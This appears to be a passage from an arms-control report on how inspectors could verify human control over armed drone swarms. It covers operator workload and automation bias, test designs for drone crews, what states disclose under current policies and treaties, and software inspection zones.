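Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a drone can search alone for 90 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (90 + 10) / 10 = 10. Each drone works alone for 90 seconds while the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other nine. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to four.

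The formula assumes that the robots are alike and need attention one at a time, at convenient moments. It leaves no time for the operator to work out which robot needs help next. It also depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so lowering that standard raises the fan-out.

Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research that put the limit at eight to twelve robots per operator. Their own system far exceeded that by letting one command move many vehicles. If an order to 40 drones takes 10 seconds, the operator spends a quarter of a second per drone. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to name a universal swarm size that one person can manage, because so much depends on the task and the interface.

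An operator can handle more drones by letting them search unattended or by commanding several at once, but neither method works for judging targets. The operator must look at each picture to judge it, and approving 40 pictures with one keystroke does not amount to judging each one.

The calculation for targets is simpler. If judging one target takes 10 seconds, 40 targets need 400 seconds of attention. A 60-second window gives each operator 60 seconds, and 400 / 60 is 6.7, so the state needs seven operators. Strictly, one should count whole reviews, because half a review is no use:

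operators = targets / (window / review time)

Here the number in brackets is rounded down and the final result up. If each review takes 10 seconds, an operator can complete six in a minute, so 40 reviews again require seven operators. The rounding matters more for longer reviews. At 25 seconds each, dividing the total review time by 60 seconds gives 17 operators after rounding up, but each operator can finish only two reviews in the minute, so the state needs 20.

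| Time to judge one target | 30-second window | 60-second window | 2-minute window | 5-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 operators | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 14 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 40 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 40 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

These minimums assume that all 40 pictures are ready when the window opens and that the operators do nothing else. If each operator spends 12 of the 60 seconds on the radio or the map, the remaining 48 allow only four reviews, and the state needs ten people instead of seven. If two people must judge every target independently, that number doubles.

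The ten seconds are also an assumption, and review times are hard to establish even in well-known cases. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that generates targeting recommendations, said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. An inspector should time the operators rather than rely on reported figures.

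A state could avoid hiring seven operators by starting the review earlier. If the drones circle for 400 seconds, one person can judge all 40 targets before the attack begins. But by then the first approval will be six and a half minutes old. At the rate given earlier, one civilian vehicle every 30 minutes, the chance that at least one has entered the valley since that approval is about 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for an approval one minute old. Inspectors should therefore ask how old an approval may be when the weapon strikes, as well as how much time the operator had to think.

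### What the large field trials measured

In "Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?", Adams and colleagues conclude firmly that one person can. They studied two commanders during OFFSET's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days of the study, one commander in a virtual-reality headset had 81 to 93 real vehicles and another 30 to 125 simulated ones. The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and counted 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates showed overload.

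This is good evidence that one trained person can keep a hundred robots moving, but weaker evidence about ordinary crews, because both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

The study provides almost no evidence about how well commanders judge targets. Coded tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives. A robot's camera read each tag and the software looked up its meaning in a table, so no commander had to decide whether a shape under a tree was a missile launcher or a tractor. The researchers also couldn't measure visual workload, because their eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so they used an average from a model instead. Visual workload is presumably the kind that would rise most if a commander had to study 40 pictures.

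The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to issue orders through it. The failing network thus took up the commander's attention while also weakening the means of control.

A claim of "one operator" can also undercount the people running a swarm. Taranta and colleagues, who built the other large OFFSET swarm for Northrop Grumman, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles in the same exercise. But their team had five human roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator who turned the plan into orders and a health engineer who monitored the network and dealt with faults. They divided the work according to how much one person could handle without being overloaded. If a state says that one person controls its swarm, inspectors should ask who else helps run it.

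Another DARPA trial involved a task a little closer to judging objects. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes robots that searched underground for objects and reported them to a single human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first field event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The team later gave the supervisor more ways to intervene. A person who checks a machine's labels can therefore catch some of its errors. The supervisor's workload also grew substantially with the number of robots, until the team improved the interface.

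### Why a quick order may be a bad order

More commands do not always give an operator more control over a swarm. After an order, the drones need time to exchange messages and take up their new positions. Verbruggen explains that a command given before they finish can have a different effect from the one intended, or even the opposite effect. If a swarm has partly split up and the operator repeatedly tells it to regroup, it may split further. Researchers call the benefit of waiting before giving another command *neglect benevolence*.

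Suppose a swarm of 40 drones needs 20 seconds to regroup after an order. After ten seconds, the operator sees that the drones are still scattered, assumes the order has failed and sends it again. If the second order makes the drones start over, they will regroup 30 seconds after the first order instead of 20, and an operator who keeps repeating the order every ten seconds will never see them regroup.

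Delay makes controlling a swarm harder because the operator reacts to a picture that is already old. If the picture takes two seconds to arrive and the order takes two seconds to reach the swarm, the swarm has kept moving for four seconds, plus the time the operator spent thinking, before it receives the order. An operator who knows about the delay will wait longer before correcting anything.

A count of commands gives inspectors a poor measure of control, because an operator who issues none for 20 seconds may be neglecting the swarm or handling it well. But if a bus appears beside a target, the operator can't wait for the swarm to settle before ordering an abort. Verbruggen cites researchers who doubt that an operator can reliably abort a mission once an emergent swarm starts to behave dangerously.

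The number of drones can change in flight as well. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones and asked them to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight or more between clips, but showed no clear pattern when it changed by two or four. They acknowledge that the task was artificial, and real software could flag a missing drone automatically. Still, an operator who copes with 40 targets after a slow build-up may do worse when 30 of them appear at once.

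### How people respond to a machine's recommendation

Seven operators with ten seconds each have enough time to judge 40 targets. They may still accept whatever the software suggests, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested human control over simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds apiece, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, after which the participant could change the answer and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and nobody told the participants whether they had been right.

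The first experiment had 135 participants and the second 423. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. This made them much less accurate. Overall, 72.1 per cent of participants' initial answers were correct in the first experiment and 65.0 per cent in the second. In rounds where the robot disagreed, 53.8 and 41.3 per cent of their final answers were correct.

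The experiment was designed to make people unsure of themselves, so the 58 per cent figure is not an estimate of a drone crew's error rate. The participants came from a university and the internet, they were under little stress, and the task did not resemble military procedure. Those who were confident in their first answer were more likely to stick to it, so clear images and training in reading them might make a crew harder to sway.

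In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same exercise. The researchers think military education and familiarity with AI may explain this but say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit and had not yet served as officers.

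*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found people even more sceptical. Participants faced ethical dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human, and none of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. Several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But the study asked about moral choices, and people may feel more entitled to an opinion on those than on a blurry infrared image. It also relied on participants' written accounts of their reasons, and people who defer to a machine may not notice that they do.

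Operators can also cause deaths by wrongly distrusting their software. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A crew that often overrules its software isn't necessarily exercising good judgement, so a test has to include cases where the software is right.

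They also cite earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving recognition software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for operators to catch.

### A test that inspectors could ask for

The experiments suggest what an operator test might look like.

The state would supply its ordinary consoles, software and procedures, and inspectors would choose the crew at random from the duty roster. The drones could be simulated, or real but unarmed. Both sides would write down the claim and the pass marks before the test, for the same reason that a state should choose its claim before an attack.

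Inspectors have the software label some wrecks, decoys and farm vehicles as air-defence vehicles, and count how many the operators reject. They also include some genuine targets with the wrong label, so that a crew can't get full marks by rejecting everything. In other runs, the operators see the same kinds of pictures without labels. If they spot 90 per cent of the wrecks without labels but only 50 per cent with them, they are often deferring to the software's labels.

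Inspectors need far more false targets to show that a crew is careful than to expose heavy deference. Suppose they plant eight among the 40 and the crew rejects all eight. A crew that accepted each false label with a probability of 58 per cent would do that only about once in a thousand tries, so eight are enough to expose deference that heavy. But a crew with a true error rate of 30 per cent would still reject all eight about 6 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, the crew would have to reject 59 false targets in a row, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 1 per cent, it would have to reject 299. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they won't be if one good decoy fools everybody.

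If the state claims that its operators approve a defined group of targets, inspectors add a 35th vehicle after the operators have approved a group of 34. The drones should not attack the added vehicle. If the state claims that its operators approve each engagement, inspectors also remove a drone and check whether its replacement waits for a new approval.

Inspectors cut the link between the crew and the drones before approval, between approval and strike, and on the final approach, without telling the crew when. Under the earlier claim, a drone that loses its link for five seconds must fly home. The military already tests how aircraft handle bad links. *GURU* (2026) reports that a DARPA programme called CODE had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. Those trials tested whether the aircraft could carry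 on, while inspectors would want to know what the aircraft did without permission.

Inspectors should test partial failures of the link between the operator and the swarm as well as a complete cut, which is easier for the crew to handle. They should slow the link down, freeze the operator's picture, or disconnect half the drones from the operator while leaving them in contact with the other half. An operator who approves a target from a frozen picture is relying on outdated information, so inspectors should record how long the crew takes to notice the freeze.

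Inspectors can test whether an operator is able to abort a strike in time by having a simulated bus pull up beside the target at a moment the crew can't predict, perhaps 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before impact. They measure how long the operator takes to notice the bus, how long the abort order takes to reach the drone and how long the drone takes to turn away. The earlier figures were three seconds to notice and two for the order to arrive. If the drone then needs one second to turn away, the operator can save the bus only if it appears at least six seconds before impact. Some abort orders should come while the swarm is regrouping, when a new command is most likely to go wrong.

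An order to halt the whole attack needs its own test, because even when individual drones receive the order reliably, most attempts can still leave at least one drone attacking. For example, if each of 34 drones has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order in time, and these chances are independent, all 34 will stop in only about 17 per cent of attempts.

Inspectors should test the full crew together, with the full number of targets, because seven operators can do seven times the work of one only if they divide up the pictures properly. Two of them may judge the same vehicle while nobody looks at another. When two OFFSET commanders shared a swarm, neither could see the other's orders until the system had issued them. When Adams and colleagues analysed the log, they found that it didn't record who had given which order. Inspectors should also let most of the targets appear suddenly and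 check that the console shows who approved what.

Inspectors should also watch whether the division of labour changes under pressure. Some swarm interfaces are designed to hand tasks to the software when the operator's workload gets too high. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of teams of people and drones in disaster response, warns that such a mode can become the template for how people are supposed to work. Operators may keep the formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. If the software takes over approvals when the workload is high, a test with ten targets and a light workload would not reveal it. Because software has already filtered and ranked what operators see, inspectors should check whether operators can open the original picture. They should also check whether operators can reject a target as quickly as approve it,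 since a console that takes one click to approve and four to refuse favours approval.

### From the test site to the battlefield

Passing the test would show that the crew could exercise the control the state claims, with that equipment and under those conditions. The state could still use a smaller crew in war, such as one operator instead of seven.

Inspectors would learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a rested crew on home ground can't judge 40 targets in a minute or stop a drone in time, a tired crew under fire is unlikely to do so. The state could blame bad luck and ask to repeat the test, which would be reasonable once or twice.

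Several things make the test easier than combat. The crew may have practised for weeks, and the drones aren't being shot at. Operators who expect false targets will also look for them. In service the software may be right hundreds of times in a row, and research on highly accurate aids suggests that operators become less vigilant under these conditions. A test with eight false targets among 40 therefore probably overstates how well the crew would perform in service. Inspectors could make only one target in 200 false, but at 40 targets a run they would need 295 runs without a mistake to collect the 59 false targets.

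Being watched can also make people perform worse. When distinguished visitors came to Fort Campbell, the OFFSET commander started clearing blocked vehicles earlier than usual to get the swarm moving for them. During the visit, 16.2 per cent of the workload estimates counted as overload, compared with 4.7 per cent after the visitors left. The commander also had a demanding launch to manage during the visit, so the audience may not explain the whole difference. Still, a crew that failed a test in front of foreign inspectors could reasonably argue that being watched contributed to the failure.

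The best remedy is probably to hide the tests in regular training, so that operators don't know when they are being tested. Airport security software does this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A state could insert false targets in the same way and let inspectors choose the pictures and the dates. Nobody should plant false targets in a real attack, where missing one might kill people. For real attacks, inspectors would have to compare the number of operators on duty and the time they spent on each picture with the figures from training. If a crew needed eight seconds per picture in training and spent one second in combat, its test result is weak evidence of the control it had in that attack.

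## What states disclose now and what a fuller exchange would add

Inspectors need certain details from a government to judge whether a crew in combat had the control that government claims. These include how many operators a swarm has, what one approval covers and what the drones do when their communications link fails. No government is known to publish these details for any swarm. Governments do publish principles and procedures, and a few documents about particular weapons reach parliaments or the press.

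### What national policies reveal

Several governments have a public policy on autonomy in weapons. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI promises human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The French defence ministry's ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons that make some decisions themselves within limits set by a commander. These policies give some indication of which claim a state would make about its swarms. They don't describe any particular weapon, and the 40 drones could probably satisfy the British policy whether or not they waited for approval.

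The United States has published much more about its procedure. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The head of research must also approve it the first time, and the head of acquisition the second. The officials check the design and test plans before development, and before troops receive the weapon they need to see that the controls and training have worked in demonstrations, that lawyers have completed their review and that somebody will monitor the weapon in service.

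The rule also covers weapons that can attack either with or without an operator's approval. If the 40 drones were American and had both modes, they would need senior approval even if their unit only used the mode that requires an operator's approval. But the directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. The Geneva experts' description depends on what a weapon can do, so drones that can work autonomously but aren't intended to could fit that description and still be exempt from senior approval under the directive.

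Other weapons are also exempt from senior approval, such as an operator-supervised swarm that defends a base against incoming drones. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. That record would be very useful to a foreign government, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish it.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. The Pentagon decides what counts as substantial. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

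Congress learns more than the public does. The defence act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to it every year on lethal autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the report must list approved systems, systems that received waivers, the dates of both, and systems still under review. The first was due by the end of 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* added legal reviews to the report and requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The Pentagon can put sensitive details of a waiver in a classified annex, and *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* allows the same for the annual report.

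Even an unclassified list of approvals would reveal only a little about human control. It would show that three officials considered the level of human judgement "appropriate", but not whether operators approve each target or only an area and a time period. A foreign government would learn more from a waiver, because it would show that a weapon had not gone through the review.

The procedure may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in September 2026, but no new edition seems to be public. If the directive changes, the Pentagon must explain the change to the defence committees within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

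Published American documents may also be out of date. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026. The revision envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The document isn't classified, but the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the revision's new chapter is about the future, but a foreign government would have known only about the official's assurance.

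Published rules also don't show how closely people follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. Still, a government whose officials don't know whether their own systems will be monitored could file a false declaration without meaning to.

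### Weapon reviews stay in the filing cabinet

A weapon review is a state's own legal examination of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but only a small minority are known to have a standing review procedure. They include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United States isn't a party, but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

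The protocol doesn't require states to publish or share their reviews. Britain has published a description of its review procedure but not the results. The United States has released a few reviews of simple weapons, and in 1997 the US Army's legal journal printed one on combat shotguns. No state appears to have published a review of a weapon swarm.

This is a pity, because an inspector could get answers to several questions from a good review. To judge the 40 drones, reviewers have to assume something about the operator. They might conclude that the drones are lawful if an operator approves each target, but that the autonomous mode is lawful only where there are no civilians. From those two conditions, another government would learn which modes exist and how the state expects its troops to use them. A state could publish the conditions without the technical data behind them.

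Knowing only that a review took place would be less useful. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough to review a net gun, but with a swarm of interceptors that chooses its own targets, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the lawyers had tested anything or had accepted the manufacturer's description.

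### Declarations, Geneva papers and the UN Register

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems and keep the ability to switch them off. They also promise to release appropriate information about how they implement these commitments, though the declaration sets no format or deadline. It had 58 endorsers when the State Department last updated its list in November 2024, but a state can endorse it without disclosing who controls a particular swarm.

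The papers that governments submit in Geneva show more about how they would interpret a rule. Bruun and colleagues cite one from August 2025 in which eleven European states made the kind of human involvement depend on the context. They also report a dispute over whether a weapon must identify targets itself, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to require all three, while most other states regard identification as part of selection. If a person on another aircraft labelled the vehicles in the valley and the drones then chose among them, a state that requires all three might not count the drones as autonomous weapons, and so might not declare them.

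In a 2022 paper, China listed the features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including the absence of any human intervention throughout the mission and the impossibility of ending it. A swarm with a working halt button would not fit that description. Inspectors should read such papers before a state's declaration, because a government can truthfully report that it has no autonomous weapons if its definition is narrow enough. The papers usually contain nothing about how any weapon in service is controlled.

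Every year since the early 1990s, the UN has asked its members to report imports and exports of tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons to its Register of Conventional Arms. The aircraft category now includes armed drones. Reporting the weapons a state owns or buys from its own industry is optional, so the Register might not list the 40 drones if the state built them at home. If the state imported them, the entry would give the number, the supplier and perhaps the model, but the Register contains no information on human control.

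Some of the most specific information reaches the public by accident. In June 2026, a report claimed that ten AI-controlled drones launched by Ukrainian forces had lost contact with their operators and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. The source was a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

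### Tanks, photographs and foreign visitors

Europe once had a far more extensive exchange of military data, which *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes adapting to armed uncrewed vehicles.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks. Every year the members told one another how many of these weapons each unit had and where the unit was based. Inspectors could then choose a declared site and, at short notice, count the weapons there. The number of inspections a state had to accept each year depended on how many units and sites it had declared.

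The treaty suited weapons that are large and hard to hide. Inspectors had no right to open containers with any dimension under two metres, since no tank fits into one, but many attack drones would fit.

Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended theirs, and Altmann calls the treaty defunct.

The Vienna Document is a political agreement under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange data every year on their forces and major equipment. The data include photographs of each type of equipment and, for tanks, figures such as main gun calibre and unladen weight. The agreement sets no limits on weapons. States announce exercises involving 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to those involving 13,000 or more. Each state must also accept a few short-notice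 inspections every year and visits to check its data.

Two lesser-known provisions would be useful for swarms. A state that introduces a new type of major weapon must demonstrate it to the other states, normally within a year. A state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation and expect an answer within 48 hours.

The Vienna Document is still valid, as Altmann notes, and many European states continue to apply it, but it has largely stopped working between Russia and the West. In February 2022, Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask about the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not answer, and it has since stopped supplying its annual data. Such an exchange cannot force a government to answer, though refusing can embarrass it.

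Altmann proposes that states exchange similar data on remotely controlled weapons, along with the weapons' size. States would also have to allow observers at exercises and inspections of their bases. He would prefer an international body to do this work, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. States could instead inspect one another, as OSCE members do, but he considers this less suitable for a worldwide treaty.

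Photographs, numbers and sizes would help inspectors recognise the drones and estimate how many operators a state would need to control them, but would not show who chooses the targets. The thresholds for announcing exercises would also have to change. The Vienna Document's threshold is 9,000 troops, while a swarm trial may involve 40 drones and a dozen people. It might be better for states to announce any exercise in which 20 or more armed drones share tasks.

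### A declaration for the 40 drones

A useful exchange would add the facts about control that today's documents leave out. The table shows a hypothetical declaration for the swarm in the valley.

| Entry | What the state declares | How another state could test it | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control modes | Two. In mode A, no drone attacks without approval. In mode B, software selects air-defence vehicles, and only the brigade commander can unlock it | Ask to see both modes in a demonstration; compare the entry with manuals and sales brochures | That the swarm can fight without its operators |
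| Number of operators | Seven for up to 40 targets, plus a commander and a technician | Count people and consoles at an exercise; compare the total with the number of trained operators | How many targets overload the crew |
| Scope of approval | Mode A: one engagement against one target. Mode B: a type of target, an area and a period | Remove a drone during an exercise and watch whether its replacement waits | That shooting down drones costs the operators time |
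| Behaviour when the link fails | Mode A: after five seconds without a link, the drone flies home. Mode B: it continues | Cut the link during an exercise | How long to jam |
| Time and area limits | No more than 20 minutes and six square kilometres per attack; in mode A, an approval lapses after 60 seconds | Place a target just outside the area, or let one appear after the deadline | How long to stay hidden |
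| Software changes | A new legal review and notice to other states if an update affects any entry above | Ask for the list of versions at two visits and compare them | How fast the state adapts to new countermeasures |

The exchange would be useful even before anyone visited a base, because other states could check the entries against one another. Suppose the state declared two operators instead of seven, with the same 40 targets, separate approvals and a 60-second attack. Each operator would have to judge 20 targets, at three seconds apiece. Other governments could ask how that works without knowing anything about the software. They could also compare the number of swarms with the number of trained operators. A state with 50 swarms, each needing seven operators, would need 350 to use them all at once. If its training schools produced 30 a year, either most of the swarms stayed in storage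 or the declaration was incomplete.

States would probably find the entry on control modes the hardest to fill in honestly. A state has to list mode B even if its troops never use it, which means admitting that it owns an autonomous weapon. A demonstration can confirm that mode A works as declared, but it can't prove that there is no undeclared mode C. Finding one would take a technical inspection, and even that might fail.

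The entry on link failure is the most dangerous to publish, because an enemy who read it would know that six seconds of jamming sends the whole swarm home. The number of operators is sensitive for a similar reason. At ten seconds per picture, seven operators can judge 42 pictures in a minute. If the defenders put a dozen decoys next to their 40 vehicles, the operators face 52 pictures and can't judge ten of them in that time. Under the declared rules, the drones would not attack the targets in those ten pictures, some of which would be real vehicles.

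A state could reduce these risks by publishing part of each entry and depositing a hash of the rest. It might announce that in mode A no drone attacks after losing its link, but keep the five-second figure secret. If a dispute arose, it would reveal the figure, and others could check it against the hash. The hash would also have to cover a long random number, because others could otherwise guess such a short secret by trying every likely value.

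This would not protect the threshold, because observers who see the link cut at an exercise can time the drones. The state could use a different threshold for such tests and declare only a maximum for the one it would use in war. That would keep the wartime threshold secret, but the test would then cover the drones' behaviour and not the actual setting.

Software can also change faster than states report it. If the state had 30 days to report an update, as the Pentagon has to report a waiver to Congress, its drones could fight for a month under rules that other governments didn't know about. Shorter deadlines are hard to meet if the software changes every week. The state could deposit the hash of each new version on the day it loads it and explain the changes later. Other governments would then know when the software had changed, but they would have to trust the state about which updates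 affected control until inspectors could look more closely. The Pentagon's test of a "substantial" difference would be risky here, because changing one line of code can determine whether a drone waits for approval.

### Why a state would leave things out

The most obvious reason to omit mode B is to avoid criticism, and perhaps a future ban. A state may also want to surprise its enemies with it. States that want to look responsible also have a reason to overstate the number of people involved, since a state can easily declare seven operators even if it will use only two in wartime.

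States that want to frighten their enemies or sell weapons have a reason to overstate autonomy. Chinese television showed Atlas apparently picking out its own target, and makers of swarm software advertise how much it can do without people. The same government might present a swarm as autonomous at an arms fair and as closely supervised at talks in Geneva. Inspectors could ask which description is right. Advertising is weak evidence, but a state would find it awkward to dismiss a question based on its own brochure.

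A government may withhold information even when its operators approve every target, because it doesn't want an enemy to know how many targets would overload them. Its refusal to disclose this number would look the same as that of a government hiding a lack of human control. A declaration should therefore let states openly withhold an entry and deposit a cryptographic hash of it, so that they don't have to choose between exposing a weakness and inventing a number.

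Some states may fear that they would reveal more than they learned. In the United States, journalists, auditors and congressional committees could expose a false declaration, while a government with no free press runs a smaller risk of exposure. An American official could reasonably object that only the United States would be held to what it declared. Visits and demonstrations would make the exchange fairer, though a closed state could still stage them.

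A state could fill in every line of the form with "appropriate to the context" and claim to have taken part. The form should therefore ask for numbers, or a yes or no, wherever possible.

### Starting without a treaty

The Geneva experts' earlier mandate ended in 2026, and the November conference gave them two more years to develop an instrument. That instrument may not be binding and may not include verification. In the meantime, states could exchange declarations without anyone's permission. Altmann suggests that states could also start keeping secure records of attacks voluntarily, to build confidence. A trusted intermediary would hold hashes of the records and, when asked, confirm that a recording was authentic. The same intermediary could hold the secret parts of the declarations.

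A voluntary exchange would let governments learn which entries are useful and which are too dangerous to share, while mistakes would still do little harm. A state could begin with the two entries that reveal the least (the control modes and the general rule for link failure) and add the rest if others did the same. If it later withdrew, as Russia did from the CFE Treaty, the others could still compare its earlier declarations with its conduct in war.

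A weakness of voluntary exchange is that the states with the least to hide would join first. Participation also tends to fall over time. More than 120 governments reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms for 2001, and far fewer do so now. Unchecked declarations could also do some harm by letting a state appear responsible just by submitting a form.

Nothing that states agreed in 2025 or 2026 comes close to such an exchange. In May 2025, 96 states took part in two days of UN General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. Bruun and colleagues found that many international discussions of AI and security in 2025 still focused more on terminology and concerns than on practical measures. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles that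 encourage states to share information about their national oversight, but the United States and China did not. None of these steps requires a state to tell another how many people control a swarm, or what the swarm does when they lose contact with it.

Governments that buy swarms may get this information sooner than diplomats. Article 36 applies to weapons that a state acquires as well as those it develops, so a party to the protocol must review any swarm it imports. Its lawyers can hardly do that without knowing the control modes, what an approval covers and how the swarm behaves when the link fails. An importing government could make the declaration part of the contract, test the entries on its own range before paying, and then publish whatever the seller agreed to release.

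## Inspecting weapons, software and links before use

Inspectors looking for an undeclared control mode would have to open a drone and trace the path a command takes to the warhead. States would prefer to keep most of that path secret.

### Opening one part of the weapon

Many experts assumed that inspectors would need all of a weapon's software, because a program that controls the weapon could hide in any part they hadn't read. Few armies would agree to that. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes a way around it. A drone is a collection of subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and weapon release, each with its own programs. Inspectors need to see only the subsystem that uses force and whatever can send it commands. The method works like this:

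1. States agree which function a person must control, such as the decision to attack, and which subsystem carries it out.
2. The state opens that subsystem to inspectors as a *verification zone*. It may keep the rest in closed *quarantine zones*, including the operating system, which Mittelsteadt thinks states are unlikely to reveal.
3. Inspectors read the code and examine the hardware in the open zone, to see whether anything there can decide to attack by itself.
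4. They list every input to the open zone and trace each one to its source.
5. If a command to attack can come from a closed zone, they assume that a computer could have made it, and they can't confirm human control. The weapon passes if every such command comes from an open zone and leads back to a person.

A state can therefore hide its fuel management or its navigation, but it can't hide anything that is able to fire the weapon.

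Inspectors should look for any program that can issue the command to attack. Mittelsteadt would have them look for artificial intelligence, which is too narrow, because an autonomous weapon doesn't need it.

His example is a drone with a separate weapon-release subsystem. But if the 40 drones attack by flying into their targets, as LUCAS does, their steering is part of the weapon, and a state that withholds the navigation software from inspectors is withholding part of the firing mechanism. The state could let inspectors examine the circuit that arms the warhead, to confirm that the warhead stays safe until an approval arrives. Once the warhead is armed, though, the uninspected software could still steer the drone into a different vehicle.

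Engineers can physically separate the zones by leaving out any connection between them. They can also build a *verification checkpoint*, a small program that checks every command to the open zone and accepts only those from listed sources. Its code can be short enough for an inspector to understand, although Mittelsteadt admits that the checkpoint may slow the weapon.

Some checkpoints would let certain messages through from closed zones and block others. For example, they might let navigation software send target coordinates but not the command to fire. This is practical because targets move, but it can let the software make much of the choice of target. Suppose the operator approves a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second, and the recognition software sends new coordinates three seconds later. The lorry has moved 45 metres by then, so the checkpoint has to accept any position within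 45 metres of the approved one. At the edge of a full car park, a circle of that radius contains dozens of other vehicles. Inspectors should ask how far the coordinates may move after an approval.

Mittelsteadt also admits that most current weapons won't fit the scheme, because their subsystems are too interconnected to divide cleanly. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they design new weapons. Opening part of a weapon to inspection gives hackers something to study, and a state has to decide whether the treaty is worth that risk.

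### Chips, hashes and stray radiation

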